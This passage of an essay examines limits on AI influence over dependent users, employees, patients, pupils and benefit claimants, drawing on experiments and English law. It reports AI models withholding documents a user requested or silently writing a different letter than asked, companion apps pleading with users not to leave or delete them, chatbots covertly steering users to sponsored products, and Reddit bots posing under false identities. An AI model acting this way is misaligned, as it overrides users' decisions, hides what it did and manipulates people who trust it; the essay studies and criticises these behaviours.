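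The ban on bringing up a child's emotions could also do harm. A teenager might ask for help with an essay about pointlessness, and the way she asks might worry a teacher. If the assistant is allowed to respond only to the essay, it may miss the only chance to ask whether she is all right.

#### A fixed age in place of maturity

Some 15-year-olds reason better than some adults, and different parts of maturity develop at different times. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and found that the ability to reason calmly reached adult levels at about 16, while self-restraint and resistance to pressure continued to develop beyond 18. A single cutoff at 18 therefore gives people access to frank information later than necessary and, if anything, ends their protection from emotional pressure too early.

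People who defend a fixed age limit usually argue that judging each child's maturity would be worse. A chatbot would have to study a child closely to do that, and would learn much more about her than her date of birth reveals. A company that knew exactly how impulsive she was could use that knowledge to sell her things.

A law could still set more than one age limit. It could forbid assistants to deceive anyone under 18, encourage them to keep secrets or simulate affection for them, but let people aged 16 and over turn on memory or ask for the assistant's blunt opinion. But each extra age limit requires a more precise age check. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that estimates age from photographs, and the best program was off by about three years on average on one set of pictures. That is accurate enough to separate most nine-year-olds from most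 adults, but it cannot tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, so a 16-year-old would have to show a document or ask a parent to vouch for her.

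## Limits for users who depend on the AI

A dependent user is a person whose emotional or practical reliance on an AI makes it hard to refuse, doubt or leave it. One example is a man of 58 who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening since his wife died. He would pass any test of decision-making capacity and can delete the app whenever he likes, but he may find it hard to refuse the companion's suggestions. An age check does not help him, and the KIDS Act's test of emotional dependency would protect only minors, so adults like him would be protected only by the general law.

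### Attachment, reliance and vulnerability

Emotional attachment is a bond with the AI itself. It makes the AI harder to refuse, because saying no can feel like hurting a friend, and harder to leave, because parting is painful. Researchers mostly measure attachment with questionnaires. For example, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, used separate scales for emotional dependence, problematic use and loneliness. People can misjudge their own feelings, so some researchers also observe what participants do when they have to part from the AI.

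Attachment to an AI can make users doubt it less, because a second opinion seems unnecessary. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal problem with either an AI that affirmed their views or a neutral one. Those who got the affirming AI felt less need to talk the problem over with a friend, partner or relative, and expected that feeling understood by that person would take more effort. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the affirming AI became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from people close to them. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

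People can depend on an AI for practical help without feeling any affection for it. Someone who has an AI keep her accounts may find it hard to stop using it because it holds all her records, and may struggle to question its work because she can no longer check it. Researchers can measure this kind of dependence directly by taking the AI away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some participants solve fraction problems with GPT-5, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, with 585 people, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. The AI users also skipped more problems, though in this experiment that difference could be due to chance.

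That result came after about 15 minutes, on a task with no reward for right answers, so it is only weak evidence about years of use. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing control. Few people need to navigate by the stars now that they have GPS. Losing a skill matters more when a person needs it to judge the AI's advice.

Users can be temporarily vulnerable, for example during grief or a mental health crisis, without having a bond with the AI or a habit of using it. This mainly makes them less skeptical, because a person in distress may lack the energy to question an answer that offers relief. They can also find it hard to stop talking to the AI at three in the morning, when nobody else is awake. Since the vulnerability may pass in weeks, a questionnaire at sign-up would miss it, so researchers look for signs in the conversations instead.

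Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for attachment, reliance and vulnerability, on four-level scales from "none" to "severe". About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Conversations rated higher on each scale were more likely to risk distorting the user's beliefs or choices. The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level in all but the severe cases.

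### What companions reply to a goodbye

Some users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a last chance to get them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

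To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

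| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaining that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

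The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, seems to refer to the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people in the conversation for about 80 seconds longer. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, and the researchers found no sign that they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 conversations in which the user wrote back, users repeated that they wanted to leave in 75% and replied politely in 43%. One participant reassured the pleading companion that it had been "more than enough".

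De Freitas and colleagues also compared two groups, one that had chatted for 5 minutes and one that had chatted for 15. The hint worked equally well on both, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship. Guilt made no measurable difference either, but 15 minutes is hardly long enough to feel guilty about leaving someone, so these experiments can't show how the same pleading would affect the widower after eight months.

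### Whether heavy use causes dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers randomly assigned the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to talk, and those who were growing lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

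In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to create versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking", which included joking, simulating emotion and showing a personal interest in the user. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

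At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet across the month, people were 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and that sadness grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once.

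The study put 23% of participants in a "dependency" group because over the month they liked the AI less but found it harder to part from. Random noise alone could produce a similar figure, since sorting people by whether two ratings rose or fell creates four groups and could put about a quarter of people in each. Much of the growth in sadness about parting also came in the last week, when participants knew that their daily access was about to end. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. About one more person ended up in the dependency group for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when they also discussed emotional subjects.

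So the AI's behaviour can cause attachment, and the attachment in this trial did not detectably improve emotional or social health. A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), was more reassuring. In it, 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

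Another way to test for cause is to have people stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up two weeks after the trial, that group was still less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help.

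The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but no larger for those who used AI for longer each day. An important limitation is that participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users would probably have refused to do.

Longer studies without random assignment suggest that dependence and heavy use reinforce each other. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. More intensive use at the start predicted more reliance on it for companionship later, and use for companionship at the start predicted more intensive use later. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness on a single question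 about emotional isolation. It did not predict later scores on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more.

Heavy use is therefore probably both a cause and a result of dependence, though the evidence that it is a cause is weaker. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned some people to stop using AI, and two weeks after the trial their problematic use did not differ significantly from that of the comparison group. Either way, hours of use are a poor basis for a limit. A cap on time would restrict a translator who works with an assistant all day, but not a widower who talks to his companion for twenty minutes each night and does whatever it suggests.

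### How conversation history can resist a change of mind

A long history with a user can also lead an assistant to withhold help when the user changes direction. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then reversed course and asked for an email or announcement to carry out the new decision. The models withheld the document in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld it in 41 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When five of the models received the same requests without the history, they wrote all 130 documents.

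Yang then tested the effect on 360 people, using a scripted assistant. Participants worked with it on a letter supporting an imaginary investment, and later asked it for a letter cancelling the investment. In one group, the assistant complied, and 88% sent the cancellation. In another, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change, and 75% sent the suspension while 12% sent a cancellation. The second group rated the assistant as no more likely to question their decision than the first group did.

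Some participants may have been happy with the switch. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension, 34 said afterwards that suspension was what they wanted, and the other 11 sent a letter that contradicted their stated intention. Even with the compliant assistant, 43% ended up preferring suspension. Nobody had real money at stake. But a user who relies on an assistant for all her letters has less reason to read each one closely, so she could easily miss a switch like this. Yang recommends that assistants disclose any important departure from an instruction outside the document itself and get explicit approval for it. An operator could apply that rule to everyone without first working out who is dependent.

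### Undue influence as a model

Under the English doctrine of undue influence, a court can set aside a gift or contract that one person obtained by abusing their influence over another. Often nobody can prove what was said in private, so the courts use a presumption. According to *First thoughts on RBS v Etridge* (Mitchell, 2001), the claimant must show a relationship of trust and confidence, and a transaction that calls for explanation. The other side then has to prove that there was no undue influence.

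The law presumes influence in some relationships, such as those between doctor and patient, solicitor and client, and religious adviser and disciple. In others, including marriage, the claimant has to prove it.

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) concerned a woman who joined a Protestant sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave her property to its superior. The sisterhood's rules forbade members to consult outsiders without permission. After leaving, she sued to get some of the property back. The Court of Appeal accepted that she had given it under undue influence, but she lost because she had waited about six years to sue. Lord Justice Lindley explained that the courts save people from being "victimised by other people", not from their own folly.

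In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords decided a group of cases in which, typically, a wife had used the family home to guarantee her husband's business debts. The Lords held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers such a guarantee. The bank can protect itself by having a solicitor explain the documents to her face to face, without her husband present. The solicitor's advice helps to show that she decided freely, but it doesn't prove it, because a person can fully understand a transaction and still be under someone's influence. Hill (2025), in *Undue Influence*, notes that the UK Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in June 2025.

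Nobody can measure how far an AI moved a particular person, which is a problem for most influence limits. This approach avoids it because the claimant doesn't have to prove that she would have decided differently. It is enough that undue influence was one factor in her decision, and once undue influence is presumed, the stronger party has to disprove it.

#### A gift to a companion

Suppose the widower's companion suggests he buy a £6,000 "forever" package so that they never have to part. He has £9,000 in savings, and he buys it.

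The chat history could show that he trusted the companion. He has talked to it every night for eight months, told it things he has told nobody else, and followed its advice about his medication and his quarrel with his brother. The payment also calls for explanation, because few people would spend two-thirds of their savings on an app. A £15 monthly subscription would not, because plenty of people buy one for ordinary reasons. On this reasoning, the company would have to show that he decided freely.

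Its best evidence would be that he had taken independent advice. Someone with no stake in the sale could talk to him with the app closed, and explain that the company might change the companion or go out of business. A message from the companion asking whether he was sure would be nearly worthless, since his trust in the companion is the reason for the check. If he still wanted the package after taking advice, he should be free to buy it.

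An operator could turn this into a limit by watching for unusually large payments. If a user was about to spend more than, say, ten times his normal monthly amount, the companion would stop promoting the purchase, and the operator would delay the payment for two days and offer a call with an independent adviser. The trigger should be lower for nonrefundable purchases, in line with the threshold rule for irreversible decisions.

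#### Where the analogy fails

A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot receive a gift. The company receives the money, but the widower may never have thought about the company, let alone trusted it. A court would have to treat his trust in the companion as trust in the company behind it, and English law does not presume that a companion has influence over its user. *Etridge* supports his case a little, because it shows that a business can lose its rights because of influence that someone else exercised. If the companion had told him to send the money to a stranger's fundraising page, the link between his trust and the recipient would be weaker still.

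Judges have also disagreed about whether undue influence requires wrongdoing. If it does, a company could argue that nobody told the model to ask for money and that it learned to do so in training. The Court of Appeal took a view that fits AI better in *Pesticcio v Huet* (2004), where it treated the presumption of undue influence as a matter of public policy that doesn't depend on a wrongful act.

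The doctrine deals with property and contracts, so it offers nothing to a user whose AI companion talks him out of seeing his brother. It also examines transactions that stand out. An app that coaxed £10 a week out of him for ten years would take £5,200 without any single payment being large enough to need explaining. And the doctrine works after the event, for people who have escaped the influence and sue promptly. A user who still talks to his companion every night is unlikely to sue at all, and even Miss Allcard, who had left the sisterhood, sued too late.

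### Objections to stricter limits

Adults are entitled to rely on whatever they like, and many rely on a priest, a spouse or a horoscope. Sharma and colleagues similarly say that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. An assistant that decided a user was too dependent to know what she wants would also be putting its picture of her above her instructions, which Yang warns against.

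Even a polite check can discourage people from acting. In Yang's experiment, 88% of participants sent a letter when the assistant simply complied, but 61% did when it first asked whether they wanted to hear its view. Some of the people this deterred may have avoided a mistake, but others may have dropped a decision they had every right to make. Such checks are best kept for large or irreversible steps. The paternalism objection is much weaker against rules that restrict only the AI, such as a ban on pleading with someone who wants to leave.

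Labelling people as dependent may also shame them. A bereaved man who sees a notice about "unhealthy attachment" may feel he has one fewer place to talk, and may hide his use from the people who could help. The farewell experiments suggest a way to avoid this. The hint worked on ordinary adults after five minutes, so banning it would benefit everyone without singling anyone out.

Identifying dependent users would also mean reading their most private conversations. Sharma and colleagues used software that produced summaries without showing them individual chats, which is a reasonable safeguard for research. But applying a limit to particular users would require flagging them, and the flags would often be wrong. Suppose one conversation in 300 shows severe vulnerability, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 30,000 conversations, it would correctly flag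 90 and wrongly flag 598, so about seven out of eight flags would be false.

That might be acceptable if a flag only made the assistant gentler, but not if it locked an account or alerted a relative. The payment rule avoids most of this, because the operator already knows what each user spends and doesn't need to read the conversations.

#### Losing support

A limit could take away something users rely on and so hurt the people it is meant to protect. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, some users reported reactions resembling grief. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the harm from such changes may depend on the kind of disruption and how it happens. Kirk and colleagues found that coldness can hurt too, with 15.8% of people feeling worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version of their AI, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

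According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas has found that companions can also reduce loneliness about as much as talking to a person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a less favourable result from an experiment in which students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to another student chosen at random, or kept a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to a student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, thinks a chatbot is a reasonable stopgap for someone who has very little company, but says nobody knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

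Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. That could mean the companions were harming them, or that unhappy people with few friends turn to companions. While the cause is uncertain, limits should preserve people's access and restrict what the AI does with their attachment. An operator that has to change a companion's personality should give users notice and make the change gradually.

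### Keeping exit easy

A rule that the AI must let users leave a conversation is easier to justify than most other limits for dependent users, because it adds to what the user can do. When someone says goodbye, the AI should reply briefly and stop, without a question, hint or complaint. If the user is in immediate danger, the AI should still urge them to get help.

An app can meet this standard, or come close. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 farewells, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. Competition is unlikely to make the other apps meet it. The hint kept people talking longest but didn't make them more likely to want to quit, so a company that gave it up would lose engagement and gain little goodwill. Training on users' approval may not help either, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

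Exit also covers cancelling and deleting. Yang collected public reports of companions that begged their users not to delete them, and one user put off a deletion after the companions cried. Operators could handle deletion on an ordinary settings page, where the companion cannot respond. For people who rely on an AI for practical tasks, an easy exit means being able to take their records and saved instructions to another service.

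It also means keeping enough skill to manage without the AI, which a settings page can't provide. In the fractions experiment, people who had used GPT-5 for hints solved 76% of the final problems, about the same as those who had worked alone, while those who had asked it for answers solved 65%. Participants chose how to use it, so the hints may not explain the whole difference. Still, an assistant could at least ask regular users whether they want the answer or help finding it.

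## Limits in workplaces, clinics, schools and government

Institutions often make an AI hard to refuse. The widower can delete his companion, however much it hurts, but a woman claiming unemployment benefit cannot take her claim to another government, and an employee who dislikes his company's assistant may still need it to book a day off. Institutions may also gain from the decisions an AI influences, as when a hospital earns more if a patient has an operation. And one system may advise on thousands of decisions, so a slight bias in it pushes them all in the same direction, whereas the biases of separate advisers partly cancel out.

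### Employees' consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation use people's personal data with their consent, but only if they give it freely. According to the law's recitals, consent isn't free if people would suffer for refusing, and it is a poor basis for using data when one side has much more power. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, therefore considers consent problematic for most uses of employees' data. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined a PwC company €150,000 in a case about its reliance on staff consent.

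The Board accepts employees' consent when they face no adverse consequences for refusing. For example, if a film crew wants to record part of an office, the employer can ask for consent as long as anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere that day. Otherwise the employer needs a different legal ground for using the data and has to show that the use is justified.

The GDPR governs data, not persuasion, but the same reasoning applies to limits on AI influence. An employer can order a roofer to wear a harness, so an assistant that keeps urging him to wear it doesn't take away a choice he had. The limits matter for decisions the law leaves to the employee, such as whether to join a union or settle a claim against the company.

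British law caps the average working week at 48 hours but lets most employees sign an opt-out. Employers may not punish anyone for refusing. Suppose a warehouse's AI assistant, which also handles holiday requests, suggests that a worker sign the opt-out. He may sign to be safe, assuming that his manager will see his answer. The assistant should explain the opt-out once, in neutral terms, and direct him to someone outside management. A clause in his contract agreeing to "personalised encouragement" would not justify encouraging him to sign, since he could hardly have refused that clause either.

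The EU's AI Act already bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Employees can't waive this ban. Under it, an assistant may not monitor the worker's voice for signs of happiness to decide when to raise the opt-out. The ban doesn't cover inferring his emotions from what he types.

### When the operator gains

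OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and annualised revenue from them reportedly reached about $100 million within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The paper builds on an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently steered them towards it. In 12 models, a short prompt asking for a table countered the sponsored recommendation, but this helps only people who suspect they need it.

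The bookshop experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* separate the effects of placement and conversation. Participants picked an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked one title in five as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted really were promoted, averaged across participants. Those who noticed no promotion scored zero.

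| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

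Putting sponsored books first made little difference, even in a chat, but persuasion made a large one. Its effect dropped slightly with labels, though that could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion reduced its effect by about 20 points. That fits the conclusion of Velez and colleagues that a company has to persuade people openly to have much effect, which makes the persuasion easier to regulate. But hidden persuasion still beat neutral descriptions by 14 points, presumably because these shoppers had come for a recommendation. People who ask a hospital's or an employer's assistant for advice are in a similar position, though they have more to lose than someone choosing a free book.

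Since labels have so little effect, it is safer to remove the incentive. British regulators did this for human financial advisers at the end of 2012, when they banned advisers from taking commission from the providers of investments they recommended. An employer could likewise forbid its AI pensions assistant to favour whichever provider pays the company.

Some financial incentives can't be removed. A hospital earns money from operations, and a benefits office saves money when people don't claim. In those cases the assistant can explain the options and leave the recommendation to a person with a duty to the patient or claimant.

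### Encouragement and informed consent in clinics

Doctors may recommend a treatment, and patients usually want them to, but doctors may not withhold information to get a patient's agreement. Nadine Montgomery, a Scottish woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk because she thought women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives.

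If a developer trained an assistant to get more patients to accept treatment, it could learn the obstetrician's habit without anyone intending it.

True statements can mislead too. Suppose a drug lowers a patient's chance of a heart attack over ten years from 10% to 7.5%. The assistant can tell her that the drug cuts her risk by a quarter. It can also tell her that if 100 people like her take the drug for ten years, it will prevent a heart attack in two or three of them, and the other 97 or so will get no such benefit. A clinic with a prescription target will prefer the first version, but the patient needs the second to decide whether the benefit outweighs the side effects.

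Encouragement is much easier to justify after a patient has agreed to treatment. A patient who knows the side effects of her blood pressure tablets may welcome a daily reminder. But she can still change her mind, so if she writes that the tablets make her dizzy, the assistant should alert her doctor instead of trying to persuade her to keep taking them. The exemption for medical treatment in Recital 29 of the AI Act doesn't cover continued persuasion in this case, because it applies only to treatment that meets medical standards.

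#### AI advice to clinicians

Patients also rely on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well clinicians do this. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

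In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the sources. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which would make them both better supported and harder to resist. Some of the overall gain may also have come from seeing the question a second time. Still, the result gives clinics reason to be cautious about relying on citations to keep their doctors critical.

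Other experiments also found that clinicians do not reliably catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent the decline. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers on clear-cut questions, but also 58.7% of its incorrect ones. A friendly tone seemed to make them agree too quickly, even when they already knew the answer.

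### The authority of an assigned tutor

Pupils don't choose the AI tutor their school assigns, and it may report their progress to their teacher. Because it is usually right, a pupil who has seen it explain hundreds of equations correctly has little reason to notice that its account of a political party's tax policy is a different kind of claim. Chatbot laws for minors restrict flattery and simulated feelings, but a tutor can influence what pupils believe without using either.

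She may also be less inclined to argue with it than with a teacher. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in trying to change it. The experiments did not study pupils, who might be more willing to argue with a machine than with a teacher who can punish them.

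In England, the Education Act 1996 forbids state schools to promote partisan political views in teaching and requires them to present political issues in a balanced way. The duty falls on the school, so a school that uses an AI tutor would have to check what it tells pupils. The tutor could also ask pupils to argue against it on contested questions and concede when they make a good point, which would show them that its position can change.

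A school may have its own interest in a pupil's decisions. If an AI tutor persuades a borderline pupil to drop physics, the school's average grade may rise while she loses the chance to study engineering. The tutor can tell her what the course involves and how she is doing, but it should leave advice on whether to drop it to her teachers and parents.

### Influence on citizens and officials

A government has good reasons to persuade people to do some things, such as claim money they are entitled to, but its interests can conflict with theirs. Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's claim, and its assistant tells her that appeals take nine months and usually fail. Both statements may be true, but they could stop her from appealing when her case is strong. The assistant should also give her the deadline, the success rate for cases like hers if anyone knows it, and the phone number of an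 independent adviser. The GDPR's recitals treat consent as doubtful when there is a clear imbalance of power, and give public authorities as an example, so the office couldn't rely on her having agreed to its terms of use.

A limit on what an AI assistant tells a claimant would not cover what another assistant tells the official handling her claim. The claimant never sees that advice, so she can't object to it.

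Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured the effect of such advice on 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food benefits but don't decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. They got 49% right without help and 76% right with suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time.

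The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so they could also measure how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with no suggestion, while seeing a correct one raised accuracy by 35 points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

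On those figures, a chatbot helps on average if its share of correct suggestions, *q*, satisfies:

35*q* > 18(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.34

An office that checked only average accuracy could therefore approve a chatbot that was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. The caseworkers would not have warned the office, because their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They also ignored a lot of good advice, getting only 65% of the hardest questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

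*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) points to Article 14 of the AI Act, which aims to keep people who oversee high-risk AI systems aware that they may rely on the systems too much. That seems a weak protection, because a caseworker can know that people trust computers too readily and still not know which suggestions are wrong.

Judges vary more in how often they follow an algorithm. In one study that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, though some would have made the same decision anyway. Other studies found that judges often overrode the algorithm. Overriding it had mixed results in a study of 62 judges. Some did better than the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though such an address predicts little about misconduct.

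An AI system can also influence a decision without recommending one. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for Colorado's unemployment office that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. If a draft omits a question about unsafe staffing, the official may never learn that the claimant had a good reason to quit. In a randomised trial on past cases, the system improved neither quality nor speed compared with unaided staff. Yet the staff rated it highly, and its results looked much better than the office's historical records, so an office without a control group would probably have called it a success.

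### A shift that no single case shows

The Colorado system may have made officials' decisions more consistent. Consistency is good for fairness, since the outcome of a claim shouldn't depend on which official handles it. But it also makes any error in the system more likely to affect all the officials' decisions in the same way.

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and refuses 30% of them. It introduces an assistant whose advice raises the refusal rate to 32%:

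100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 more refusals

An official who handles 500 claims would refuse about 160 instead of 150. Chance alone often moves that number by 10 in a year, so neither she nor her manager would notice. The claimants couldn't tell either. Most of the 2,000 cases would be borderline, with a respectable reason for refusal in the file. If auditors reread 400 of the year's files, they would come across about eight of the affected cases and might reasonably agree with all eight decisions.

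The agency as a whole would see 32,000 refusals instead of 30,000, a difference far too large to be chance. But it could still blame a change in the economy or in who was applying. To find the cause, it would have to process a random selection of claims without the assistant. With about 8,400 claims in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference. Only the agency can run that test, so a limit on this kind of influence has to require the agency to run it.

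*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm for every decision makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. That doubt is partly justified, because two hundred officials with different prejudices can wrong just as many people as one biased assistant, and the agency can correct the assistant for everyone at once, though only after it finds the error. Magesh and colleagues describe a system Michigan deployed in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

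### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that language models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best, and an account posing as an ordinary member published it. In one version of the experiment, a model first inferred the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the instructions for that step, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model that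 the users had given informed consent.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The gap is hard to interpret. The human figure includes hastily written replies, and the analysis covered only 478 of 1,061 posts because people had deleted the rest.

The bots also posted under false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% adopted a social, professional or experiential identity and 65% claimed authority from personal experience.

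The members had asked other people to change their minds, which is more consent to persuasion than most people give, but they had not agreed to take part in research, let a machine profile them, or hear invented stories of abuse. The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. That may be true of this design, but Velez and colleagues also hid their persuasion and tested it on people they had recruited to use their chatbot.

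#### What followed

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier and called the study exceptionally challenging. In non-binding advice, it told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

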